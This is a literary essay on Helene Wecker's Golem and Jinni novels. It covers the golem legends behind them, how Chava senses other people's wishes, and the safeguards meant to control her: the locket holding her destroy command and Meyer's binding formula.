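# Helene Wecker's The Golem and the Jinni: a created servant without a master

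## The story and the legends behind it

*The Golem and the Jinni* is a historical fantasy by the American novelist Helene Wecker, set among the Jewish and Syrian immigrants of New York in 1899. Its main characters are Chava, a golem, and Ahmad, a jinni. In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure brought to life with sacred or magical words to serve or protect. A jinni is a spirit in Arab tradition and a long-lived creature of fire in Wecker's novels. Wecker has told their story in three volumes, *The Golem and the Jinni* (April 2013), *The Hidden Palace* (June 2021) and *The Gates of Midnight* (15 September 2026). A golem is normally bound to the will of a master, but Chava's master dies in the first chapter.

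### How the book began

Wecker grew up in a suburb of Chicago and spent seven years in corporate jobs before she entered the writing programme at Columbia University in New York. She is Jewish, and her husband, who also grew up in suburban Chicago, is Arab-American, with a father from Syria. At Columbia she was writing linked, realistic short stories about the two families, in which a Jewish girl and an Arab-American boy kept crossing paths, but the stories were going badly. In Blackbird's *A Conversation with Helene Wecker* (2015), which records a November 2014 talk with students, she recalled complaining about them to a friend in the workshop. The friend had seen that Wecker's bookshelves were full of fantasy and science fiction but her stories had none, and told her to bring in something fantastical next time, still about the families. Wecker turned the girl into a golem and the boy into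 a jinni. According to BookPage's *Helene Wecker* (2013), the premise came to her that same day, and the writing then took seven years.

Wecker had meant to write a short story. Her classmates read the first twelve pages and told her she had a novel, and the events of those pages now fill roughly the first 120. In early drafts Yehudah Schaalman, the villain who makes the golem, left the book after the opening chapter. A few years in, while writing about the wizard who had captured the jinni in the desert, Wecker noticed that she had given him Schaalman's furrowed face and tangled beard, and decided the two were the same person. The plot that joins the two halves of the novel grew out of this unplanned connection.

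### The first novel

In Wecker's *The Golem and the Djinni* (2013; the title uses the British edition's spelling), Otto Rotfeld, aged thirty-three, has ruined the furniture business he inherited in the town of Konin. He wants to go to America and he wants a wife, but women avoid him. He walks to a shack in the forest to see Schaalman, who sells love charms and dabbles in the riskier parts of Kabbalah, the Jewish mystical tradition. Rotfeld orders a golem that can pass for a woman. Schaalman tells him that any golem will be obedient and asks what else he wants. Rotfeld remembers his younger sister, who drowned and was the only person he ever cared for, and asks for curiosity and intelligence. He also wants the golem to be proper. Schaalman takes the money and warns him that every golem eventually runs amok and that he must be ready to destroy her.

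Schaalman also advises him to leave her asleep in her crate until they land. Two nights out of Hamburg, feverish and afraid that he has paid for a lump of clay, Rotfeld goes down to the hold and wakes her. He has appendicitis and dies on the surgeon's table before morning. His death breaks the mental bond through which she felt his needs, and the wishes and fears of five hundred steerage passengers crowd into her mind instead. She has no ticket, and when an officer tries to detain her in New York harbour, she jumps into the Hudson and walks ashore along the bottom.

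A retired rabbi, Avram Meyer, recognises that she is a golem, takes her in and names her Chava. In a 2013 review for Strange Horizons, Abigail Nussbaum describes the life he arranges for her. Chava never sleeps and likes repetitive work, so she cleans his rooms, finds a job in a bakery and takes in piecework from the neighbours. At night she must stay indoors, because a respectable woman does not walk the streets alone. Meyer worries that he will have to destroy her.

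In Little Syria, at the southern tip of Manhattan, a tinsmith named Arbeely is meanwhile repairing an old copper flask. When he touches his soldering iron to the engraving, a blast throws him across the shop and the jinni appears on the floor as a naked man. Arbeely passes him off as his new apprentice, a good cover for someone who can heat metal with his bare hands. The jinni takes the name Ahmad because he likes the sound, and spends his nights exploring the city. He seduces a young heiress, Sophia Winston, without considering how the affair may harm her.

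The two meet by chance one night soon after Meyer's death. In the scene that *Hadassah Magazine* printed as Wecker's *Book Excerpt* (2015), he sees that a woman standing alone in a park is made of living earth, and she tells him that he is made of fire. She blurts out what she is and runs, horrified at herself. He follows her home at a distance, cheerful for the first time in weeks. They begin to walk the city together after dark, and his company makes it possible for her to go out. They often quarrel on these walks, mostly about what they owe the people around them. Chava worries about her neighbours and about keeping her secret, while Ahmad thinks he owes nobody anything.

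Chava marries Meyer's nephew, Michael Levy, who runs a hostel for newly arrived Jewish immigrants, without telling him that she is a golem. Schaalman comes to New York looking for a way to live for ever and learns that he is the reincarnation of the wizard who trapped Ahmad a thousand years before. He murders Michael and tries to control both the Golem and the Jinni. After a confrontation in a ballroom, Schaalman ends up sealed in the same copper flask. In the opening chapter of *The Hidden Palace*, which the Jewish Book Council published as an excerpt, Ahmad buries the flask and the wizard's spells in September 1900 in the Syrian desert valley where he once lived. He then sails back to New York, where Chava is waiting on the pier.

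The first novel leaves open whether they will become a couple. Wecker told the students that an earlier draft had settled the question, and that her agent found it too much like the wedding at the end of a comedy. She rewrote it with more loss and some hope.

### The golem of legend

The word *golem* occurs once in the Hebrew Bible, in Psalm 139, where it means something unformed. Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, wrote the Jewish Virtual Library's encyclopaedia article *Golem*, which has additions by Moshe Idel. The article traces the medieval legends to a short tale in the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and lore. In the tale, the sage Rava makes a man and sends him to Rabbi Zera. Zera speaks to the man, gets no answer, and orders him back to his dust.

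In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, Jewish pietists in Germany developed a ritual for making a golem, based on the *Sefer Yetzirah*, or "Book of Creation", which describes how the world was created from numbers and the letters of the Hebrew alphabet. They shaped a figure from untouched soil and walked around it, reciting combinations of letters with the name of God. To undo the work, they walked the other way and recited the letters in reverse. They made the golem as a mystical exercise and gave it no job to do.

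Stories of golems that work for their makers appear among German Jews from the fifteenth century. The servant grows larger every day, until its maker has to stop it before it overpowers the household. He does this by rubbing out the first letter of the word *emet* ("truth") on its forehead, which leaves *met* ("dead"). Storytellers first told this about Elijah, a rabbi of Chelm who died in 1583. Scholem estimates that they did not move the legend to Prague until the second half of the eighteenth century, when they attached it to a far more famous scholar, Rabbi Judah Loew, who had died in 1609. In the Prague version, Loew makes the golem to serve him and turns it back to dust when it runs amok and endangers lives.

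The National Endowment for the Humanities' *Golem Revival* reports that neither Loew nor his disciples ever mention a golem, and that the story first appears in the early nineteenth century, about a servant who fetches water and chops wood. The same essay places the golem's change from servant to defender in Warsaw in 1909, when Judah Rosenberg published a book about Loew's miracles and passed it off as an old manuscript. Scholem regards the golem's part in fighting the blood libel, the false charge that Jews committed ritual murder, as entirely a modern literary invention. Most people now know Loew's golem as the defender of Prague's Jews against persecution. Peter Schäfer, in *The Golem in Berlin*, his introduction to a 2016 exhibition catalogue, gives defence as Loew's purpose, and The Story Museum dates the protector to the sixteenth century.

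Wecker grew up with stories of the golem as a protector. In *Under the Influence of Golems*, she writes that she could not remember where she had first heard of Rabbi Loew; the tales seemed always to have been there. In the novel, Schaalman accordingly tells Rotfeld that golems exist for protection and brute force, and his warning that they can run amok goes back to the legend of Chelm. But Chava spends her days in New York cleaning and baking, which is closer to the life of the golem who carried water.

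Some old sources suggest that a golem could be female, although Schäfer calls the golem male in principle until Cynthia Ozick's story *Puttermesser and Xanthippe*. Sefaria's *The Bride of Golem* translates a 1625 report by Joseph Solomon Delmedigo, a rabbi from Crete, who repeats a story that Solomon ibn Gabirol, the eleventh-century Spanish poet and philosopher, created a woman who waited on him. When someone denounced him to the authorities, he showed them that she was not a complete creature and took her apart into the pieces of wood and hinges from which he had built her. This is hearsay, written down more than five centuries later, and the hinges suggest a machine more than a golem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solomon Ibn Gabirol* calls her "some sort of female automaton" for household chores. But *The Bride of Golem* also includes a commentary by Rabbi Horowitz in which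 some combinations of letters produce male creatures and others female ones, so the idea did not depend on the ibn Gabirol story alone.

Wecker does not include ibn Gabirol in her list of influences. She had deliberately not read Ozick because she feared that a better writer's golem would displace her own. She first came across a female golem in a short story by Naomi Kritzer, a friend from college.

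### What Wecker changes

Schaalman at first laughs at Rotfeld's order, because he sees a golem as a lumbering slave that cannot think. The one he builds can converse in whatever language people use with her, so she would have passed Rabbi Zera's test. She weighs what she can safely reveal, and strangers take her for a widow. Some of this has precedents. Scholem notes that golems can speak in a few sources, and Schäfer mentions tales in which the golem becomes conscious, asks to go to school or falls in love, and grows less obedient as it does so. Empathy is rarer in golems. When Publishers Weekly's *Evoking the Old World* (2013) raised the point, Wecker explained that she had wanted to make the golem more interesting without taking away her innocence.

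Wecker's larger change is to divide the master's role between two people. In the Prague story, one man makes the golem, commands it and can end it. In the novel, Schaalman makes Chava for money and stays behind in his forest, while Rotfeld, who knows no magic, owns her for a few hours and dies. The danger in the legends is that the golem will stop obeying its master. Chava has no master to obey, but she still has a golem's strength and urge to serve.

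Nussbaum thinks Wecker's handling of Jewish tradition is shallow, and one of her examples is hard to answer. As he names his price, Schaalman jokes that a virtuous woman is more precious than rubies and that this one's virtue will be guaranteed. But the Hebrew of Proverbs 31:10 means something closer to "a woman of valor", and the verses that follow praise her accomplishments. The pun works only in English, and Schaalman is speaking Yiddish, so the problem remains even if he is cynically twisting scripture on purpose, as he might well do.

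Her other objection is that spoken spells bring the golem to life and destroy her, which erases the all-important role of the written word in Jewish mysticism. The opening chapter only partly supports this. Schaalman writes two commands on a piece of paper, one to give life and one to destroy. On the ship, Rotfeld unfolds the paper and carefully sounds out the Hebrew command for waking her. The command is therefore written first, and speaking it puts it into effect. The paper also survives Rotfeld, and after Meyer's death Chava finds it in the pocket of her cloak, with the destroy command still on it. Speech is also part of the tradition, since the medieval pietists recited their letters aloud.

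The novel leaves out the learning. The pietists had to master long tables of permutations, and they believed that the work demanded exceptional holiness. Rotfeld thinks the words are gibberish, but he reads them aloud and they work. This is much closer to a fairy-tale spell than to the *Sefer Yetzirah*, and Nussbaum has a point here.

Wecker has never claimed to be faithful to the legends. She told the students that the golem was her own inheritance and she could do what she liked with it. She felt less free with the jinni, because jinn appear in the Quran and are a fact of life for many Muslims, and because no two of the stories she read agreed about them. She still made up the rule that water puts them out, because she thought Ahmad needed a weakness. She later found that the rule conflicts with a story in the *One Thousand and One Nights*, in which a jinni rises out of a lake.

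### The jinni's captivity

Before his capture Ahmad could fly unseen on the wind, take the shape of any animal and enter people's dreams. The wizard put an iron cuff on his wrist, which holds him in the form of a man, and shut him in the flask, where a thousand years passed like a single moment. In the passage of Wecker's *The Golem and the Jinni* that *Blackbird* reprinted in 2015, he has barely got to his feet in the tin shop when he sees the cuff and stares at it in horror. Then he takes Arbeely by the throat and demands to know where the wizard is, so that he can kill him. He knows little more than that a wizard did this to him. He doesn't remember how or why, and Wecker gradually explains this in chapters set in the desert. He still has his heat, but he can no longer speak his own language, which no human tongue can pronounce, and other jinn are terrified of the iron he wears.

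The cuff does not affect Ahmad's will, however. Arbeely knows his grandmother's stories about creatures trapped in lamps and flasks, but Ahmad grants no wishes. He cannot see why he should attend weddings or funerals. When Arbeely offers him a stake in the business, he feels caught, because a stake means responsibility. He tells a disapproving neighbour that his life is his own.

Chava's case is nearly the reverse. No cuff holds her, and she has the strength of a dozen men, but Schaalman promised Rotfeld a creature who would not even wish to disobey. Gillenwater's (2015) review, *The Golem and the Jinni, by Helene Wecker*, opens with her line to Ahmad, "We're our natures, you and I." The two respond very differently to losing their former lives. Ahmad wants his freedom back and hates the man who took it. On the morning after Rotfeld's death, Chava watches the sailors lower his body into the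 sea, leans over the rail to judge the water's depth, and wonders whether it might be best to follow him.

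## How Chava senses wishes and why she wants to obey

Obedience comes with any golem, so Schaalman does not have to build it into Chava. He has some influence over the rest of her temperament, and in the opening chapter of Wecker's novel he is proud of it, though he promises only to try. He is surprised when his client, Rotfeld, asks for curiosity, intelligence and propriety. After years of selling love spells to lonely men, he had expected a request for motherly kindness, sexual appetite or both. He wonders whether Rotfeld knows what he is asking for. Rotfeld never asks for kindness, yet Chava later starts helping people.

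Schaalman also tells him that a maker can alter a creature only so far from its basic nature. Even with good manners, she will still be a golem, who protects her owner without thinking and harms others to do it. Her obedience goes deeper than a prisoner's, because a prisoner can obey while wishing he were elsewhere, and Schaalman has promised that she won't wish that.

### The bond and its breaking

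Chava wakes in the hold already knowing Rotfeld's name and that he is her master. He wants her to open her eyes, and she does so before he says a word, so his wish is enough without an order. When he winces, she feels a dull ache that echoes his. Twice she tells him that he is in pain, and both times he says it is nothing. Through the bond, she knows things that her master denies aloud, but she does nothing about the pain until he whispers "Help me". The command strikes her "like an arrow". She leaves the crate and carries him up the stairs, although a minute earlier he had told her to lie still in it until they reached land.

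Chava protects Rotfeld without any command. When a doctor in steerage presses on Rotfeld's abdomen and he screams, she snatches the man's hand away. Rotfeld explains that the doctor has come to help. Later, as the ship's surgeon and his assistant cut Rotfeld open, Wecker writes that any lesser creation would have throttled them both. Chava keeps still, though her hands twist and clench at her sides, because she remembers what Rotfeld said about the doctor and that the same doctor brought him to the surgery. Rotfeld's remark probably saves two lives. Chava uses the intelligence he paid for to restrain the nature that came with the clay, but she also has his words to guide her, and Wecker does not show whether she could have restrained herself without them.

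Under the ether, Rotfeld's mind goes quiet. Chava reaches for him and finds no needs or desires, and their connection snaps with his last breath. When she touches his face, she hears the wish *Please stop that*, although neither of the other men has spoken, and she takes her hand away. The surgeon says that they tried their best, and she answers him in English. Before the operation, she had only stared when he spoke English and had argued in Yiddish. Her gift for languages seems to arrive with other people's wishes, once Rotfeld's no longer fill her mind, though Wecker doesn't explain how the two are linked.

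Chava senses that the five hundred people in steerage want sleep, a glass of water, a moment alone with a lover, or to go home, and that one of them is afraid the ship will sink. She turns and runs. Wecker suggests that it is as though Chava's mind, with no commands to guide it, were reaching for a substitute and finding everyone on board. Chava later gives much the same explanation in a passage quoted in *On the Shoulders of Giants*, Herzig's (2021) essay on the female golem. She says that a golem senses its master's thoughts and responds without thinking, and that the ability remained after her master died.

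### Commands, sensed wishes and judgement

A command is anything Chava's master orders or wants. It reaches her through their bond, and she acts on it. A sensed wish is anyone else's desire or fear. Wecker writes that the ship passengers' wishes lack "the driving force of commands", yet Chava's limbs twitch with the urge to respond, and each wish feels like a small hand plucking at her sleeve. She can refuse a sensed wish, though refusing is uncomfortable. On the ship, her judgement, meaning her own estimate of what will happen if she acts, can keep her from acting on one. Wecker never shows it keeping her from obeying a command from Rotfeld, and if Schaalman is right, she would never try to resist one.

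Reviewers often describe Chava's ability as mind-reading. Gillenwater describes her as detecting "thoughts and desires", and the sequel's publicity on the website *Tales of the Golem & the Jinni* describes her as hearing "thoughts and longings". Chava herself uses the word "thoughts" when she talks about masters. But in the first chapter she senses mainly what strangers want or fear and how urgently, and very little about why.

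Wecker described this limit in her talk with students, which Blackbird published. Chava can tell that two people in a room have a crush on each other but not why, as if she were looking in through a window. In the novel's sixth chapter, which the online bookseller Litres offers as a sample, Rabbi Meyer has nightmares about losing her in a crowd and finding her surrounded by a mob. She senses them less clearly than waking thoughts, but well enough to know that he is afraid both for her and of her. When he mentions an old quarrel with his nephew Michael, she senses that there is more to it but not the details. She also cannot always tell whose mind she is sensing. According to the study guide Shmoop's *How It All Goes Down*, when Schaalman recognises her in the bakery where she works, she senses that someone has seen what she really is but doesn't know who.

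Chava could not do any of this in the early drafts. Wecker told the interviewer Dani Crickman that she added it three or four years into the writing, but told the students it was four or five. The first Chava had free will but so little insight into people that test readers found her too much like a robot. They lost patience when she couldn't tell that two characters were obviously flirting. Wecker sulked for a week, then went back to the beginning and rewrote every scene with Chava, asking who was near her and what they were feeling.

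Wecker thinks the change gave Chava agency, odd as that seems for a compulsion, because she could now decide what to do in light of what others were doing. The earlier Chava did not feel other people's wishes, but this freedom was of little use to her because she could not tell what was happening around her and blundered about.

### Two days at sea

After Rotfeld's burial Chava goes back down to the hold, climbs into the crate and pulls the lid over herself. The strongest wishes on the ship still reach her. A little girl is wailing for a lost toy horse, and a man in second class who has gone three days without a drink can think of nothing but brandy. Chava feels an urge to climb out and help them both, but she remembers how suspiciously the passengers looked at her on deck and stays where she is.

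This is mostly a case of judgement overriding a sensed wish, but Rotfeld's instruction to lie still in the crate until they reached land may also influence her, even though he is dead. Wecker gives her reasons of her own to stay in the hold. She is afraid of discovery, and it is the only place where she has not felt in danger. If the instruction does still affect her, the effect is weak, since the sound of cheering makes her curious enough to go up on deck before the ship has docked.

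The drinker is the harder case. He is trying to make a fresh start, so he wants to stay sober, but he also wants brandy, and on the third day the craving is much stronger. Chava seems to sense only the craving. If she had brought him a bottle, she would have satisfied it and ruined his attempt to stay sober. Her caution protects him, but she holds back out of fear for her own safety, not concern for his sobriety.

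The next morning the passengers sight land. For the moment they have everything they wished for, and down in the hold Chava feels "an unexpected and blissful relief". She has done nothing for any of them, but their wishes have stopped pulling at her.

The officer who finds that Chava has no ticket orders her to come with him, takes her by the arm and threatens to use force. He is not her master, so his order does not compel her. But she senses that he doesn't want to force her and would much prefer it if she disappeared. She begins to smile, because she can do that for him, and jumps over the rail. The jump also spares her questions that she could not have answered without giving herself away. The officer may not get what he wanted, though. Chava grants his wish literally, but he wished to be rid of a nuisance and now has a widow overboard in front of a crowded deck.

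### The boy, the bakery and the alley

On her first day in New York, Chava senses the hunger of a poor boy in the street, takes a knish from a man and gives it to the boy. A furious crowd gathers, and Meyer, who has been following her, pays for the knish. Chava was right that the boy needed food, but she helped him by robbing someone else. She can sense how strong each person's desire is, but not who has a right to the food. Her fear of exposure, which kept her in the crate for a day and a night, doesn't stop her from taking the knish.

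Chava senses that Meyer is wondering whether he ought to destroy her, and she becomes wary of him. He tells her to judge people "by their actions, not their thoughts", a line that Shmoop quotes. He is partly pleading for himself, but it is good advice for someone who senses wishes, because people have many wishes that they would never act on and would be sorry to see granted.

Chava's mistakes in Meyer's rooms are gentler. In Litres' sample, he brings home *The Boston Cooking-School Cook Book* to occupy her, and she bakes him a coffee cake. He eats two slices and calls it one of the best he has ever tasted. The next morning he finds the parlour table covered with muffins, biscuits, pancakes and gingerbread, about a week's food for one old man. He speaks lightly, but she senses his dismay. "You wish I hadn't," she says, and is ashamed. Her ability helps only after she has used up the flour.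 Meyer had not been wishing for muffins during the night, and she could not have learned from his wishes what eggs cost or how quickly muffins go stale.

Meyer suggests taking the surplus to Michael's hostel. Chava wants to protest, because she baked for Meyer and not for strangers. But she sees that he is offering her a graceful way out and hopes she will take it, so she says she'd be happy to. She clearly has wants of her own, but she gives this one up within seconds. Then he asks her to choose her own name, hoping this will help her become independent. She thinks about it, says no, and asks him to choose. Picking a name only to satisfy his hope would not have made her more independent. He decides that she is right, since parents name children, and gives her his grandmother's name.

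At the hostel Michael opens the box and wants an almond macaroon, his favourite since childhood. He resists and closes the lid, intending to send everything to the kitchen. Chava tells him he should try a macaroon. When he says they are his favourite, she starts to reply, catches herself and says only that she is glad. She uses her ability more neatly here than anywhere else in these early chapters, because the wish is harmless, she leaves the decision to him, and she remembers to hide how she knew.

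Michael then suggests that his uncle find her a job at Moe Radzin's bakery, which SuperSummary calls a good fit, since she never needs a break. Shmoop's *The Golem and the Jinni Chapter 8 Summary* adds that sensing minds makes her good with customers. A shop also removes most of the difficulties she had in the street. Customers say what they want, pay for it and are served in turn, so she doesn't have to take food from one person to satisfy another.

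Her worst failure involves Anna, a friend and fellow assistant at the bakery, who is pregnant and about to marry her lover, Irving, and move with him to Boston. Anna takes Chava to a dance hall, and Chava fetches Ahmad. In Shmoop's account, Anna finds Irving drunk with another girl, and she and Irving fight in the alley outside. Chava and Ahmad arrive as Irving slaps Anna. Chava beats him so badly that she would have killed him if Ahmad had not restrained her. Ahmad then tells Anna that a strange man attacked Irving and ran away.

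Schaalman had warned Rotfeld about violence of this kind, but he was talking about a golem defending her owner. Gillenwater likewise connects Chava's "cold frenzies of violence" with her bonds to masters. In the alley, though, Chava has no master, and Anna has no bond with her and has given her no command. Most likely, Chava sensed her friend's fear at close range while a man was hitting Anna, and it set off the same protective urge that had made her snatch the doctor's hand away from Rotfeld. This time nobody told her to stop until it was almost too late. On the ship, Chava had responded differently to commands and sensed wishes, but she responds to a wish to be safe from a blow as she would to a command.

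Even if Chava was acting to protect Anna, she misread her. Anna needed Irving to stop, but she had been planning to spend her life with him. When Chava comes round, she is horrified. According to Shmoop's *The Golem and the Jinni Chapter 19 Summary*, she feels guilty and also partly blames Ahmad for making her "forget [her] caution". She does not claim that her nature made her do it, although a golem could say so with more justification than a human.

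### Whether it is kindness

The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's short review says that Chava serves no master, "not technically, anyway", and feels compelled to help everyone whose fears or desires she senses. Herzig goes further and argues that in a way all humans have become her master. On this view, there is little kindness in what she does. She helps because she was built to serve, and with Rotfeld dead she serves whoever is nearest. Her relief when the passengers sighted land fits this view, since it had nothing to do with having helped them. If sensing a wish bothers her like an itch, she may grant it to stop the discomfort rather than out of generosity.

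Herzig also distrusts what Chava says about herself. She tells Meyer that she likes doing his housework and that it makes her feel better. But she has just described how uncomfortable her presence makes him, and Herzig suspects that she both says this and does the work to put him at ease. The suspicion is fair, because someone who feels other people's displeasure as a physical tug has every reason to claim to be content. The baking scene partly answers it, because Wecker tells the reader directly how good it felt to work in the kitchen all night, and Chava isn't saying it to please anyone. A sceptic can reply that her maker could have built that pleasure into her too.

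But that reply would also rule out human kindness, since nobody chooses what moves them. A man who can't bear to hear a child cry, and gets up at night to see to her, is still being kind, even though he is glad when the crying stops. Most people would think less of him if it didn't hurt him. Chava hears more people than he does and their wishes pull on her harder, which makes it harder for her to choose. But she could still choose on the ship, and in the hostel she chose well on behalf of a man she had just met, who had not asked her for anything.

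The macaroon, then, is a small kindness. Carrying Rotfeld up from the hold is not, because a command left her nothing to decide. The knish falls in between, since it fed a hungry child but she seems to have acted before thinking about anyone else. Chava can be kind despite the compulsion, but it makes her kindness very hard to recognise, probably most of all for Chava herself, who can rarely say what she would have done without the pull of someone else's wish.

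Ahmad gives Chava a way to find out whether her goodwill is only a way of quieting other people's wishes. Herzig describes him as the one being whose feelings she cannot intuit. She doesn't feel oppressed by his needs, and she spends time with him because she enjoys it. If she only wanted to quiet wishes, she would have no reason to bother with him.

The Jinni is not quite so closed to Chava in the novel. On the night they meet, in the chapter that *Hadassah Magazine* excerpted, Wecker writes that "the force of his curiosity" overwhelmed what self-possession Chava had left. That sounds much like a sensed wish, but it could also be ordinary pressure, since he asked her what she was, told her his own secret and asked again, all within hours of Meyer's death. Herzig's description fits their later friendship better than this first meeting.

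The Jinni's company doesn't make Chava safer. She is with him on the night she nearly kills Irving, and she has a point when she blames him for her lost caution, because she is always on her guard among humans. But he does give her practice in getting to know someone slowly, by listening and arguing. Late in the novel, when she has to work out where he has gone, she can do it because she knows him ("She knew; she knew him," quoted in Gillenwater).

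## Safeguards, new masters and the second golem of The Hidden Palace

Schaalman warns Rotfeld that every golem eventually runs amok, and his only remedy is that the owner must be ready to destroy it. After Rotfeld dies, the problem passes to Rabbi Meyer, who has never been Chava's master but has reason to believe the warning.

### Meyer's choice

When Meyer was a young man, a teacher secretly showed him how to make a golem. He made a very small one and, according to SuperSummary, ordered it to kill a spider. It kept attacking the spider long after the spider was dead. Meyer destroyed the golem in horror. His teacher told him that any golem comes to enjoy wrecking things and then can't hold back. Shmoop's *Rabbi Avram Meyer* quotes a line saying that all golems "share the same essential nature".

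This is weak evidence about Chava. Meyer's golem was a student's work, while Schaalman built Chava to be intelligent. The little golem also had a master and ran amok while carrying out his order, so the lack of a master cannot have been the cause. Meyer seems not to notice this, and months later he decides that Chava needs a new master.

First, though, Meyer teaches her. In Litres' sample, he rehearses a cover story with her in which she is a young widow from near Danzig and he is her social worker. At Michael's hostel, he leaves her alone in the parlour with some sixty men overhead. One of them, queueing for the toilet, wishes he had a newspaper, and there is one on the parlour table. Chava says "No" aloud, goes out and paces the corridor, gripping her elbows, until Meyer fetches her. On the way home, he suggests that her life would be easier if people dropped their manners and took what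 they wanted. She thinks about it and answers that it would be easier at first, but then people might hurt each other, grow afraid and still go on wanting. Meyer takes this as a sign that she may be ready for a job.

Much of what he teaches her is concealment. He says she must never tell anyone what she is and will have to lie to everyone she knows. This protects her from the mob in his nightmares, but it also keeps the people around her from knowing that she might need to be stopped. Given that risk, his blessing when he names her is odd, because he prays that she will be "a protector to her people". That is a golem's traditional work, and Schaalman said it would lead her to hurt others.

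Meyer is also old and ill. The Forward's *Debut Novelist Helene Wecker Dreams of Jinnis (and Golems)* calls him Chava's "first guardian", and he dies after only a few months. On the night she finds his body, she wanders off and tells Ahmad, then a stranger, what she is. No harm comes of telling him, but she could not have known that beforehand.

### The locket

The next morning Chava finds the envelope with the two commands in her cloak. In the chapter that *Hadassah Magazine* excerpted, she opens the first fold of the paper and glimpses Hebrew letters through the gap. She is strongly tempted, though Wecker leaves open whether it is to read the words or to use them. Chava puts the envelope in a drawer, takes it out again, pushes it under her mattress and sits on it. She wonders why the Rabbi gave it to her. In fact he had taken it out while preparing to bind her to a new master, and he died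 with it in his hand. Later she puts the paper in a large gold locket, which she wears all the time.

Nothing restricts the destroy command to a master or a magician. Rotfeld woke her by reading the other command aloud, so presumably any friend or enemy who has the locket and can sound out the Hebrew could destroy her.

In a public conversation that Schwartz (2023) published as *Robots Get Religion*, Wecker called Chava's locket "her fail-safe switch". Wecker explained that Chava wants the locket because wearing it lets her allow herself to be in the world, knowing that someone can remove her from the world if necessary. Without it, Chava feels that she is too much of a threat.

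The locket would be hard to use in an emergency. Someone who knows what it holds would have to get close enough to take it, open it and read the words before a creature with the strength of a dozen men reached him. It also offers no way to restrain Chava without destroying her. Using the command in the alley would have saved Anna's lover, but it would have killed Chava when Ahmad needed only to hold her back for a while. The locket probably helps Chava mainly on ordinary days, when it lets her go to work without feeling reckless.

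### A husband and a formula

Marriage to Michael Levy gives Chava something like the life Rotfeld ordered her for, as a respectable wife looking after her husband. It makes her less conspicuous but does little to make her safe, because Michael does not know what she is when he marries her and so has no reason to watch for trouble. In *The Hidden Palace by Helene Wecker*, Byrnes (2021) describes Chava worrying in the sequel that a human husband would eventually die and might find out what she is.

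His uncle's papers also give Michael the means to enslave Chava. After coughing up blood one winter night, Meyer had decided that he could never destroy her and would have to bind her to someone else before he died. His doctor gave him less than six months. The formula he worked out required that Chava "have to consent freely to the removal of her will", according to Shmoop's *The Golem and the Jinni Chapter 11 Summary*. Shmoop's page on Meyer describes this condition as his own compromise to spare her a bad master, while in both chapter summaries he discovers it in his research. Either way, it must have eased his conscience, since she could refuse.

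But Chava could use the veto only before she was bound again. If a re-bound golem is as obedient as the one Schaalman promised Rotfeld, agreeing would be the last choice she made for herself, and she could never want to take her consent back. Meyer has a heart attack before he can discuss any of this with her.

After the Rabbi's death, Michael clears out the flat, gives the books to charity and sweeps the papers, including the formula, into a bag. Michael, an atheist who once told his uncle that all he saw in religion was "superstition and subjugation", now owns written instructions for subjugating a golem. Meanwhile Schaalman has moved into Michael's hostel under a false name. When Chava realises the danger, she gathers up the Rabbi's papers and Schaalman's own and gets Anna to hide them, but she accidentally leaves a few behind. Schaalman kills Michael and finds the formula among the pages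 she left.

### Schaalman as master

Schaalman now needs Chava's consent, and he gets it by threatening Anna. He finds Anna at the dance hall and offers to let her go if Chava will take him as her master. Chava agrees at once, and the formula works, so consent given to save a friend's life evidently counts as free.

This is a bad flaw in Meyer's safeguard, and it is worse for Chava than it would be for most people. A golem who cared nothing for Anna could have refused. SuperSummary adds that Schaalman had put Anna under a soothing spell, so Chava could probably sense very little fear from her. If so, Chava acted because she understood the danger to Anna and decided to save her, not because she sensed a wish. This is the sort of judgement Meyer had hoped she would learn.

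Her gift had not helped her against Schaalman either. When he came into the bakery earlier in the novel, she could not feel his desires, "as though they'd been deliberately excised" (quoted in Shmoop's *The Golem and the Jinni Chapter 22 Summary*).

Schaalman first commands Chava to seal Ahmad in the copper flask. He remembers both the incantation from his earlier life as the wizard ibn Malik and how badly casting it weakened him, so he tells Chava the words and has her cast it. Ahmad tries to use the destroy command, in the one real test of that safeguard, but fails because Chava fights back. In SuperSummary's account, he takes out the paper, while in Shmoop's *The Golem and the Jinni Chapter 29 Summary* he snatches the chain from her neck, and she throws him into a mirrored column. She is about to kill Saleh, an ice-cream seller who has followed them, when Ahmad tackles her.

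Saleh picks up the flask and seals Schaalman inside it. Shmoop says that he uses the words from the locket, but those words destroy golems, and Chava survives. In SuperSummary's more plausible version, Saleh, who speaks Arabic, repeats the incantation he has just heard, while Schaalman is too confused by the memories of his past lives to resist. Schaalman's hold over Chava ends and she stops attacking, but the spell kills Saleh.

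Chava doesn't break the bond herself, or even slow down, in either account. She had been walking the city with Ahmad for months, but one command was enough to make her attack him. Meyer intended his formula to prevent a golem that nobody controlled, but it put her under the control of a murderer, and two people had to risk their lives to stop her.

Chava's rescue of Anna also does not keep them close. At the end of the first novel, they walk in Central Park with Anna's baby. By the time of the sequel, according to Fantasy Literature's *The Hidden Palace by Helene Wecker*, Anna has avoided Chava for years because she now knows what Chava is and how strong she is.

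### Yossele and Kreindel

Schaalman is such a bad master that his example does not settle whether a golem would be safe with a good one. *The Hidden Palace* is a better test. Lev Altschul, a devout rabbi and widower on the Lower East Side, finds some old books of secret knowledge while mobs are attacking Jews in eastern Europe. In Byrnes's account, he works day and night on a golem, Yossele, which he means to send to a rabbi in Lithuania as a weapon. His daughter Kreindel, who has learned what she can by spying on the boys' lessons, helps him build it. A fire in their building keeps Yossele in New York, and Kreindel ends up in an orphanage uptown, where she hides him in the basement. *The Golem & the Jinni Trilogy*, a page on Helene Wecker's website, calls him "her only friend and protector".

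Yossele is a much simpler creature than Chava. Fantasy Literature notes that Altschul was in poor health and lacked Schaalman's skill. Altschul also didn't need a golem that could pass as human. Schaalman thought such a golem nearly impossible to make, partly because it would have to be self-aware enough to converse. Yossele is therefore presumably closer to the silent servant of legend.

Chava, by contrast, has had years of practice. She has learned to block out much of what she senses, and she stays away from crowds. Worried that people at the bakery will notice that she never ages, she trains at Teachers College and gets a job teaching cookery at Kreindel's orphanage. At her interview she explains that she first taught new bakers by rote, but switched to teaching them the chemistry because she remembered how much clearer everything became once she understood yeast. Yossele has had no such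 education, and he is unlikely to get one in the basement where he is kept. Starkston, in *Review of The Hidden Palace by Helene Wecker*, says that he has not learned Chava's hard lessons.

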